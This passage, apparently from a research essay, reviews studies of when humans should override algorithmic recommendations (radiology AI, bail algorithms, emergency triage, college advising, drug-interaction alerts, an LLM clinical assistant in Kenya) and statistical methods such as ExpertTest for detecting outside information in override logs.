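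The radiologists did behave this way. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they reported higher probabilities with it than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them. When the formula implied a move in the wrong direction, showing the AI's prediction increased their average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. When it implied a move in the right direction without overshooting, error fell by 0.095.

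From these results, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an organisation should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. In a later experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded weakly to AI more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Whether to show people the prediction therefore seems to depend on the task.

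People may give their extra information too little weight when they see an AI prediction, and a log of overrides would not reveal this. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* also varied radiologists' access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it had the most to add. When radiologists saw the AI's prediction too, the pattern reversed, and they ended up farther from a fully informed benchmark in those cases. Some loss of the history's influence is reasonable because a good AI reading of the image leaves less for the history to settle, but the observed loss was about 2.6 times what that would justify.

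The radiologists stayed as active as before but paid less attention to the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues had found no significant interaction between AI and history on average, but an average over all cases can hide a reversal in the cases where history matters most. A radiologist who never opens the notes can't override the AI based on what they contain, and the log will record only that she accepted the recommendation.

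CheXpert leaves out clinical history partly because removing identifying details from such text for training is slow manual work. A model that reads the notes moves them from U (information the model lacks) to X (information it has), and radiologists who still adjust for them out of habit would count them twice.

### Restraint and feedback

Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. Freestyle chess, in which players may consult programs during the game, was once the favorite counterexample. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, a pair of American amateurs won the first tournament in 2005. Some grandmasters failed badly because they interfered too often, whereas the best freestyle players overruled the program only a handful of times a game. The article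 describes the best teams' advantage over the best software as shrinking, if not already gone.

A large field study shows that people who override AI in hospitals get less reliable feedback than chess players, who soon find out whether a move was good. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after a health system introduced an AI that flags such clots. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots in the first year of use and 12 percent by the second.

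The radiologists may have learned from seeing which flagged patients really had clots, or they may have begun to defer to the AI. The study doesn't yet show which. The rejection rate also doesn't show how carefully a radiologist checked. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the AI's alerts accepted 91 percent of the clots it flagged. Those who hovered over 8 percent of alerts and those who hovered over 45 percent both accepted 81 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the group that hovered least was bypassing the system and the group that hovered most was actively vetting it.

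Follow-up scans give only limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, both radiologist and AI found no clot on the second scan in 54 percent of cases. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8 percent of patients had a second scan within that time, and doctors presumably ordered it for the patients they were worried about.

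Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody can measure a human-AI team's advantage at the moment of decision, because the true outcome is not yet known. A doctor deciding whether to trust extra information she has can rely only on the record of earlier cases. Nigel Harvey, in Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, advises business forecasters to keep such a record so that they can see whether their past adjustments were too large or too small. He also expects adjustments to work better when the forecaster knows something that was not used in the statistical forecast, and when more than one person estimates the size of the change.

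A sales planner can follow that advice easily, because she sees the month's sales figure whether or not she changed the forecast. A bail judge who overrides a recommendation to release a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have returned to court.

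## Statistical tests for outside information in a log of overrides

Analysts can use a log of thousands of bail cases to test whether judges often have information the algorithm lacks, as long as the log also includes cases in which judges followed the recommendation. A single case isn't enough to tell whether the judge had such information. Analysts look for cases in which the algorithm had the same inputs but judges made different decisions, and then check whether those differences match what happened afterwards.

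### Three parts of a human decision

Suppose an AI has identical inputs for 100 emergency room patients, 40 of whom need hospital care. The doctors admit 80 and send 20 home. If they picked the 20 at random, about 8 of them would need hospital care. If only one does, the doctors probably had outside information, perhaps from talking to the patients. If 8 do, the doctors chose no better than chance.

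The total of 80 is a separate matter. It reflects how cautious the doctors are with patients who have these inputs, and anyone who knew their habits could predict it from X. In symbols, a human decision Ŷ has three parts:

Ŷ = m(X) + s + e

- m(X) is the average decision that people make for cases with inputs X. This is the judgment part, and it may be good or bad.
- s is the part of the remainder that predicts the outcome Y among cases with the same X. This is the sign of outside information.
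- e is the part of the remainder that does not predict Y. This is noise.

People can respond to a real event and still add only noise. Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the Louisiana State University football team lost unexpectedly. The judges were responding to something no risk score includes, but football results have no bearing on what a defendant will do.

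Differences between people can be mistaken for outside information. Suppose the night doctor admits patients more readily than the day doctor, and neither uses any information beyond the inputs X. If night patients are sicker than X indicates, the night doctor's extra admissions will predict bad outcomes and so look like they were based on outside information. Assigning patients to doctors at random would prevent this.

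### The lens model

Psychologists have made a similar split since the 1960s with the lens model equation, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. An analyst fits two linear regressions on the same inputs. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the human's judgment. The equation then breaks down the human's accuracy:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the correlation between the human's judgments and the outcomes.
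- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the regression that predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from X.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the human's judgments and the regression that predicts those judgments. It measures how consistently the human follows a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high when the human weighs the inputs in the way that best predicts the outcome.
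- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors: what the first regression misses about the outcome and what the second misses about the human.

If G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0.3, the first product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the second is 0.3 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.129. Their sum, r, is about 0.63.

In this example, a regression that uses only X reaches a correlation of 0.70, higher than the human's. Adding the part of the human's judgment that X does not explain raises the correlation to 0.73, so the human's judgment still adds something to the formula. A linear model of the human's own judgments reaches G × Rₑ = 0.63, about the same as the human, because the gain from removing the human's inconsistency nearly cancels the loss from discarding any outside information.

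C reflects both outside information and nonlinear uses of X. For example, both very low and very high potassium are dangerous, and a straight line can't represent that. A doctor who worries about both extremes will be right in cases where the linear formula is wrong, so C will be positive even if she has only the chart. Her advantage in that case is better judgment, and developers could match it by adding a nonlinear term for potassium to the formula.

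Analysts can replace the linear regressions with more flexible models and check how much of C remains. The remainder is more likely to come from outside information, although an even more flexible model might explain it. Comparing cases with identical inputs avoids this problem, because any function of X gives the same value for all of them.

### ExpertTest

Alur and colleagues built their 2023 test, ExpertTest, on that comparison. Its null hypothesis is that, once X is known, the human's decision carries no further information about the outcome:

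H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The test has four steps.

1. Pair up cases that have identical inputs, or inputs as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the human's actual decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the human made for the other. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000. The p-value is roughly the share of these reshuffled logs that contain as few errors as the real one.

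If people decided using only X and noise, each case in a pair was equally likely to receive either decision, so swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. If swapping usually makes the decisions worse, people were distinguishing between cases that can't be told apart using X alone.

When a system gives yes-or-no recommendations, two cases with identical inputs get the same recommendation. If the human decided them differently, exactly one of the two decisions was an override. The test therefore compares overrides with accepted recommendations, and it needs a log that records both.

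#### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whether to hospitalize each one. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. A physician can also ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but the score leaves this out.

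The researchers treated each decision to hospitalize as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned as an inpatient within 30 days. They then compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules for hospitalizing everyone above a certain score.

| Rule | Share hospitalized | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
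|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86 percent | 55 percent | 99 percent | 24 percent |
| Score above 0 | 88 percent | 53 percent | 99 percent | 19 percent |
| Score above 1 | 80 percent | 60 percent | 98 percent | 33 percent |
| Score above 2 | 73 percent | 66 percent | 97 percent | 43 percent |
| Score above 7 | 40 percent | 79 percent | 73 percent | 84 percent |

Three of the four cut-offs were more accurate than the physicians, but ExpertTest suggested that the physicians still had something to add, which a comparison of accuracy alone could miss. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the decisions did not change the number of errors, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Swapping increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2.

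A fair coin tossed 44 times comes up tails at most twice in about one of every 18 billion attempts. The reported p-value was below 0.001, the lowest result possible with 1,000 reshuffles. But the test needs a lot of data because so few pairs are informative. With 100 pairs, the count was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, which most researchers would not accept as evidence.

The physicians' low accuracy comes mostly from the judgment part of their decisions. They hospitalized 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had an adverse outcome. That caution may be reasonable, because a measure of accuracy weights an unnecessary night in hospital the same as a missed bleed. The most accurate cut-off, a score above 7, would have sent home 27 percent of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

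Differences between hospitals could also explain the 42 pairs. Alur and colleagues matched patients on the nine inputs, so a pair could include patients from different hospitals. If one hospital admitted patients more readily and received sicker ones than the inputs indicated, swaps would tend to make the decisions worse even if no physician used outside information. Matching within each hospital, or better still within each physician's patients, would rule this out.

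#### How much the information is worth

ExpertTest detects outside information but doesn't measure how much it would improve decisions. Alur and colleagues studied the same patients again in 2024 to measure this. Exact matching was too fine, because it split 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They instead sorted patients into seven groups that no simple decision tree could usefully divide further. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups.

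Adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions for 724 held-out patients reduced the average squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the physicians' decisions helped more in some groups than in others. One policy relied on physicians only in the group where they helped most and automated the other 86 percent of decisions. It reduced unnecessary hospitalizations from 77.0 to 53.6 percent of the patients without an adverse outcome.

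The policy caught 97.4 percent of adverse outcomes, below the 99 percent expected under clinical guidelines, so Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real triage. Still, a hospital could use this kind of analysis to decide where physicians most need the authority to override.

The seven groups are weaker evidence of outside information than the identical pairs. A physician could tell apart patients within a group without outside information, by combining the nine inputs in a more complicated way than the decision trees did. Matching cases on the system's score instead of its inputs has the same weakness. Two patients can reach the same score with different blood pressures, and a physician who distinguishes them may just be weighing blood pressure better.

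### Bail judges and selective labels

A swap is possible only when the analyst knows both outcomes. The triage researchers could see whether patients who went home came back, but a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offense outside. If a judge detains one of two identical defendants and releases the other, the log contains an outcome only for the one released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which people see outcomes only for the option they chose.

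*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem in a study of 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

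#### Comparing judges with the algorithm

A strict judge may have little misconduct among the people she releases simply because she releases so few. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores instead:

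ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

ΔM is zero for a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does and overrides it only to release more or fewer people. It is negative if she ranks them better than the algorithm and positive if she ranks them worse.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. Guessing those outcomes doesn't help, because the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all detained defendants would have behaved well or badly.

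The researchers used the court's shift system to fill in the missing information. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so the judges received similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the rate for everyone below that score. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent. They estimated that 13.8 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing would commit misconduct if released, compared with 14.7 percent of all defendants.

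At equal release rates, the judges' overrides led to an average of 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm alone would have, or about 15 percent of the average misconduct rate. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. About 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points). The version of the study that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same 90 and 10 percent split.

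The law in this city tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results barely changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so the results probably don't reflect judges pursuing other goals. Judges' performance was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after adjusting for chance, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

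#### A model of the judges' own decisions

The best judges might have weighed the algorithm's inputs better than it did, or they might have used information it lacked. To find out which, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. For each group, they trained a model to predict which defendants its judges would release, using only inputs the algorithm had. Each model captures how its group usually weighs those inputs but leaves out anything else that affected its decisions. The researchers then estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if every judge had kept the same release rate but followed their group's model.

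The two models led to nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's. The two groups of judges also overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They therefore used the shared information in much the same way but differed in how they departed from their models. High-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had useful outside information. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Low-skill judges' misconduct rates averaged 3.5 points above the algorithm's, and their predictable use of the inputs explained only 0.7 points of that.

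Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They chose the high-skill judges because they seemed likely to beat the algorithm, and both models performed much like the algorithm, so the high-skill judges were almost bound to beat their model. The similar performance of the two models is more informative, because if the best judges had simply weighed the inputs better, their model should have done better too. The models could also capture many nonlinear patterns, which resolves much of the ambiguity in the lens model's C.

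It is less clear what the high-skill judges knew. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant had a telephone number and what a court officer thought of the case. Low-skill judges were much less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. But when the researchers added facts from the reports to the models, the high-skill model improved only slightly, so most of the high-skill judges' advantage must have come from something the researchers hadn't coded.

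The evidence on what misled the low-skill judges is better. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The arrest was new information only about that defendant, but low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate did not detectably change.

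The average result alone would favor limiting the judges' discretion, but the 10 percent who beat the algorithm are a reason for the court to keep some of it. It is hard to choose which judges should keep it, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. How often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't help identify them either.

### College advisors and their notes

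College advisors do more than accept or reject a recommendation. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of doing badly, and advisors met the students and decided how to help. A randomized trial found that an intensive version of this program raised grades and graduation rates. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advisors contributed by using information the software lacked.

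The five advisors in the trial logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 possible actions they took in each. After removing incomplete records, Schechtman and colleagues tested 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They adapted ExpertTest by pairing similar students and swapping the advisors' actions instead of predictions. They also looked for actions that were associated with bad outcomes, because advisors may give the most help to students who are already in trouble.

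The test gave significant results for five actions. Developing a degree plan was associated with a higher grade average that term. Telling a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about slow progress toward a degree were each associated with a lower one. Recommending a schedule was associated with the student returning the next term. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values ranged from 0.040 to just under 0.050, so the evidence is much weaker than in the triage study.

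#### Why the log cannot settle it

Schechtman and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of outside information, and it helps more because of the circumstances that this information describes. They prove that a log of inputs, actions and outcomes cannot establish all three conditions without further assumptions.

An invented example shows why. Half of a group of students with identical inputs receive a recommended schedule. Of those, 80 percent return the next term, compared with 40 percent of the others. At least three explanations fit:

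- Advisors find the half of the students whose jobs or health make an ordinary schedule unworkable, and they design one that fits. Without it, only 30 percent of these students would have returned. A new schedule would make no difference to the others.
- Students who already plan to return ask for a schedule. The advice has no effect.
- Advisors give schedules to a random half of the students, and a schedule raises anyone's chance of returning from 40 to 80 percent.

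Only the first is expert targeting, but all three produce the same log. The proof similarly constructs two causal models that generate identical data, only one of which contains expert targeting. Passing the test establishes only that the action changes some students' outcomes, that outside information influences the advisors' choices, or both.

The researchers therefore coded the reasons that advisors gave in their written comments about meetings. Some comments described clear outside information. One advisor scheduled classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another advised a student to drop a math course after hearing that the student felt uncomfortable in it and wanted to retake it in the summer.

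The comments also helped explain why three of the actions were associated with low grades. Of the 166 reasons coded for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment. Advisors were evidently reaching out to struggling students, which makes it less likely that the action itself did harm. Missed appointments recur, so the university could also feed them into its software, whereas advisors need discretion to act on rare facts like the health condition.

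For recommended schedules, the comments supported an explanation that relied less on the advisors' skill. Students often asked for help with next term's schedule, and those who ask probably intend to return anyway. This matters for the study's main estimate, that two-thirds of the advisors' actions were plausibly expertly targeted, because it counts every use of the five actions, including schedules that advisors routinely recommended to most students.

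### Limits of the tests

All of these methods depend on an accurate record of X. Schechtman and colleagues did not have the software's risk scores, and they matched students mainly on facts from the time of enrollment. An advisor who reacted to last term's poor grades could therefore appear to have outside information, even if the software had the same grades. Hospital charts can cause the opposite error, because a test result that arrived after the recommendation will look like part of X. Saving a copy of the software's inputs at the time of each recommendation would prevent both errors.

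Even with a complete record, exact matching is impossible when there are many inputs. The triage study had only nine inputs, and when the researchers formed as many pairs as possible, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly. A model that uses hundreds of measurements may never receive the same inputs twice.

A different problem arises when a decision changes the outcome. If treatment prevents harm, or close supervision prevents a crime, the correct decision to provide it can look like an error. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting an urgent procedure as an adverse outcome, whether or not it worked. But being admitted to the hospital may itself make a patient more likely to get a procedure, which would make the physicians seem better informed than they were. In these hospitals, a specialist usually made the later decision about the procedure, which limits this bias but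 doesn't remove it.

The bail results are open to the same doubt. High-skill judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to require supervision before trial, and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from the terms they set for release rather than from knowing whom to release. Developers who check overrides against outcomes before training on them will face the same problem. Schechtman and colleagues recommend experiments that randomly assign students to advisors, and better records of what the algorithm recommended and how advisors used it.

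None of the tests can classify an individual override. In the triage study, two pairs went against the physicians, so perhaps two of the 42 that went in their favor did so by luck. The log doesn't show which two, or whether a physician knew something reassuring about the patient who went home or something worrying about the one who stayed. Even a high-skill judge may detain someone on a hunch, and a low-skill judge may have noticed the fact that matters. Of the records in these studies, only the advisors' comments give a person's reason for a particular decision.

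## Clinical alerts: asking for a reason at the moment of override

The college advisors' comments were useful because they included reasons. Many hospitals also ask doctors for a reason every time they override a medication alert, but most of the answers don't show whether the doctor had outside information.

### From the order to the stored record

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied the alerts at 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alert system worked in five steps.

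1. A doctor orders a drug on the computer.
2. The software compares the new drug with the patient's list of active medications, using about 5,000 rules on which drugs interact.
3. If a rule matches, an alert appears. For life-threatening pairs, the doctor must stop the interacting drug before she can go on. For pairs likely to cause serious injury, a pop-up describes the danger, often suggests what to do, and lets her cancel the order or override. For milder interactions, she sees a notice that doesn't interrupt her.
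4. To override a pop-up, she must choose a reason from a menu. Four options are specific: she will monitor the patient, she will change the dose, the patient has taken the two drugs together before without trouble, or no other drug would do. The fifth is "Other", which lets her type an explanation.
5. The system stores the two drugs, the date, the prescriber and the reason.

Outside information can enter this process at two points. Someone can correct the medication list before the doctor orders the drug, in which case the alert never appears. Otherwise, the doctor can type what she knows in step 4. If her patient has stopped taking the older drug, none of the four specific reasons fits, so she has to choose "Other" and explain. If she picks "Will monitor as recommended" because it is quicker, the log will show a promise to monitor an interaction that can't happen, but not what the patient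 told her.

Even if a doctor types an explanation for the override, the next doctor will see the same alert unless someone also corrects the medication list. The explanation may also go unread. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some override reasons deferred to another person, although other users often can't see override reasons.

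### What doctors choose from the menu

The largest of these logs comes from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts there over two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Most alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and some were clearly unnecessary. For example, a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose could set off several alerts.

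The log lists "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was itself a menu option, for 37.7 percent of the overridden alerts and "Physician Approved Override" for another 43.3 percent. The other options included "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Consulted Physician, OK Received". Apart from "Other", they all name who reviewed or approved the override, and none gives a fact about the patient. Doctors would have chosen from the same phrases whether or not they had outside information.

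Doctors could also type a reason, but they did so for only 0.3 percent of overrides, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few of the rest were informative. One explained that a patient had received all the prescriptions that day because they were struggling with refills due at different times.

The menu of override reasons in the American practices was more specific. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides of middle-level alerts, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. These prescribers may not be typical. The last column of this table groups their reasons for overriding.

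| Reason in the log | Number | Share | Outside information or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 43.9 percent | Neither; a plan to manage the risk |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 84 | 16.9 percent | Neither; accepts part of the advice |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 16.1 percent | Unknown |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 15.7 percent | Outside information, if true |
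| Other, with an explanation | 18 | 3.6 percent | Depends on the text |
| More than one reason | 16 | 3.2 percent | Depends on the reasons |
| No reasonable alternatives | 2 | 0.4 percent | Judgment that the drug is worth the risk |

A doctor who chooses "Will monitor as recommended" is saying she will prescribe the drug and watch for the harm. She isn't disputing the alert, which may have advised exactly that. She may have weighed the benefit against the risk, but the code doesn't show this, and it doesn't reliably show what she did next. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 of these overrides and found that doctors had ordered the monitoring in time in only 43. Many of the other doctors may have chosen the reason just to get past the pop-up.

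"Patient has already tolerated combination" is the only specific option on the menu that gives a fact about the patient's history. The rules used only current medications, so they did not take this history into account. As with the earlier patient who had taken both drugs for a month, adding the history to the record would not by itself stop the alert. The reviewers accepted the claim if the patient had been on the newer drug for at least five half-lives, roughly the time a drug takes to reach a steady level in the body. This was true in 63 of the 78 cases. In the other 15, it was too early to say that the patient tolerated the combination.

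The hospitals could themselves have supplied some of this history to the software. Of the 80 entries in which doctors put only "Other", 47 were for patients whose notes showed earlier prescriptions for both drugs. Developers could write a rule that checks for such prescriptions and, if it finds them, suppresses or shortens the alert.

Only 18 of the 496 entries included an explanation. In four, the doctor wrote that the patient no longer took one of the drugs, and in two that the patient was tapering off one. In three more, the doctor had told the patient not to take the two together. These nine are clear information overrides, but probably an undercount because most doctors who chose "Other" typed nothing. The menu's wording also limits what a log can contain. Only one of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists "medication list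 out of date" as a reason for overriding an interaction alert.

Some doctors override an alert because they want more information before they decide. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A doctor who repeats the measurement may suspect that the reading the system used is wrong, and analysts would need the second reading to tell whether she was right.

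### How reviewers judge an override

Because the stored reasons contain so little information, researchers usually ask pharmacists or physicians to decide afterwards whether each override was appropriate. Slight and colleagues' reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. Of these, 45 risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin), 26 harm to the heart, and 13 priapism (a prolonged and painful erection). The remaining 40 involved seizures, infection, weakened drug effects and other problems.

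These are reasons to worry about a pair of drugs, and in the first screen the reviewers mainly judged the pair. A doctor who chose "Will monitor as recommended" when her patient had stopped taking one of the drugs would have failed that screen, and her override would have looked the same as one by a doctor who had ignored a real danger.

Two pharmacists in Riyadh considered more of the patient's situation by reading the electronic records behind 307 overrides, and they judged 79.5 percent of the overrides appropriate. They had sampled most types of alert in similar numbers, so that figure isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides, most of which concerned duplicates. Doctors did worst on alerts for newly recorded drug allergies, where the pharmacists judged only 43.2 percent of overrides appropriate.

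That low figure may reflect carelessness, but unrecorded facts could also contribute to it. Suppose a chart lists a penicillin allergy, and the patient explains that the drug once upset his stomach, which isn't an allergy. If the doctor prescribes penicillin without recording the conversation, the pharmacists will see an allergic patient who received the drug. They can't consider a reason she never wrote down, and they shouldn't assume she had a good one, because then no override would ever count as inappropriate.

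Across the studies in the systematic review, reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate, and for drug interactions the range was 0 to 95 percent. Some of this spread must come from differences in the alerts and the criteria. Within a study, reviewers usually agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong if the chart they both read is incomplete.

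An override labeled "appropriate" can also rest on outside information or on judgment. For example, many of the studies accept "will monitor" as a good reason. The label can help a hospital decide which alerts to drop, but not whether to correct a rule or collect a new input.

Reviewers have even less information when the system never asks for a reason. In the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, alerts appeared beside the order and doctors could continue without responding. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 of these alerts for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. Because the system stored no reasons, they added a "nondecidable" category and used it for six of the doctors' responses.

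Six is a small number, and the reviewers may have been too confident about the rest. Their agreement on whether a doctor had responded appropriately was low (kappa 0.28), although they settled their disagreements by discussion. Most overrides were easy to justify, though, since the reviewers judged only 7.3 percent of the alerts relevant to the patient.

The chart review in Seoul also showed that a log can miss overrides. The log classified 200 of the 382 sampled alerts as overridden, but the reviewers counted 355 overrides after reading the charts. Doctors had often removed an order when the alert appeared and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. An analyst who compared overrides with accepted alerts, as the triage test does, would have put many of these cases in the wrong group.

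### Comments that exposed faulty alerts

Typed comments can be valuable even when most doctors leave none. At the hospital group that ran the practices Slight and colleagues studied, a student reviewing overrides noticed by chance that some comments sounded angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then examined the 120 alert rules, out of 282 in use, that had received at least ten comments. It compared a sample of the comments with patients' charts and the logic of the rules.

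They found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken, meaning that an alert had fired at least once when, by the rule's own logic, it shouldn't have. Another 13 worked as written but left out important data that was in the patient's chart. The remaining 45 had neither problem.

One broken rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one. Doctors replied with comments such as "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The rule didn't recognize carvedilol as a beta blocker because the drug database classified it as an alpha/beta blocker. Carvedilol was on the medication list that the software had checked, so the doctors were correctly overriding the alert based on their judgment rather than on information the software lacked.

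Another broken rule warned of low or missing potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin. It fired whenever the potassium field contained text, such as "hemolyzed" (meaning blood cells in the sample had burst), instead of a number. After developers corrected it, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

A third rule told doctors to check patients' blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. It also fired for patients using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the test. Here, the doctors did know something the rule didn't account for, which was how the patient received the drug. That information was already in the order, so developers could add it to the rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a similar mismatch in an alert about suicidal patients. The alert fires on a diagnosis such as depression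 in the patient's general problem list, rather than on the diagnosis that brought the patient to the hospital.

Comments work well for finding such faults because each fault affects many patients, so a hospital needs only a few doctors to complain, whereas a fact about one patient is lost if that patient's doctor says nothing. Aaron and colleagues could also check complaints about a rule against the rule and the chart. They could not have confirmed a comment about something that only the patient had told the doctor, so it would not have counted against the rule.

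Ranking rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment was slightly worse than a random order at finding faulty rules. Searching the comments for words and punctuation that suggested irritation worked better, as 16 of the 20 highest-ranked rules were faulty or could be improved, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group decided that staff could read them all. It now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with the irritated ones highlighted.

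### Why clinicians reject a language model's advice

Drug alerts apply fixed rules to a few fields. Assistants built on language models can read a clinician's free-text notes, so she can type in information they would otherwise lack. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tested one such assistant, AI Consult, in two large studies. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

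When a clinician finishes a field such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then continue without changing anything.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits, with about half of the clinicians using AI Consult. Penda tracked how many visits clinicians "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. It didn't use a menu of reasons. Korom and colleagues give three possible explanations for a high rate: clinicians didn't see the alerts, saw them but didn't read them, or read them and chose not to act, which is the only case where they decided against the advice.

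A comparison group helps separate these explanations. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and stored the alerts it would have shown. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts did hardly better than those who couldn't. Both groups left 35 to 40 percent of visits in red, so many of the early "rejections" were probably not decisions about the advice. Slow software had delayed some responses, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Once Penda fixed the delays and began coaching clinicians, the rate among those with access fell to 20 percent, while the other group stayed at about 40.

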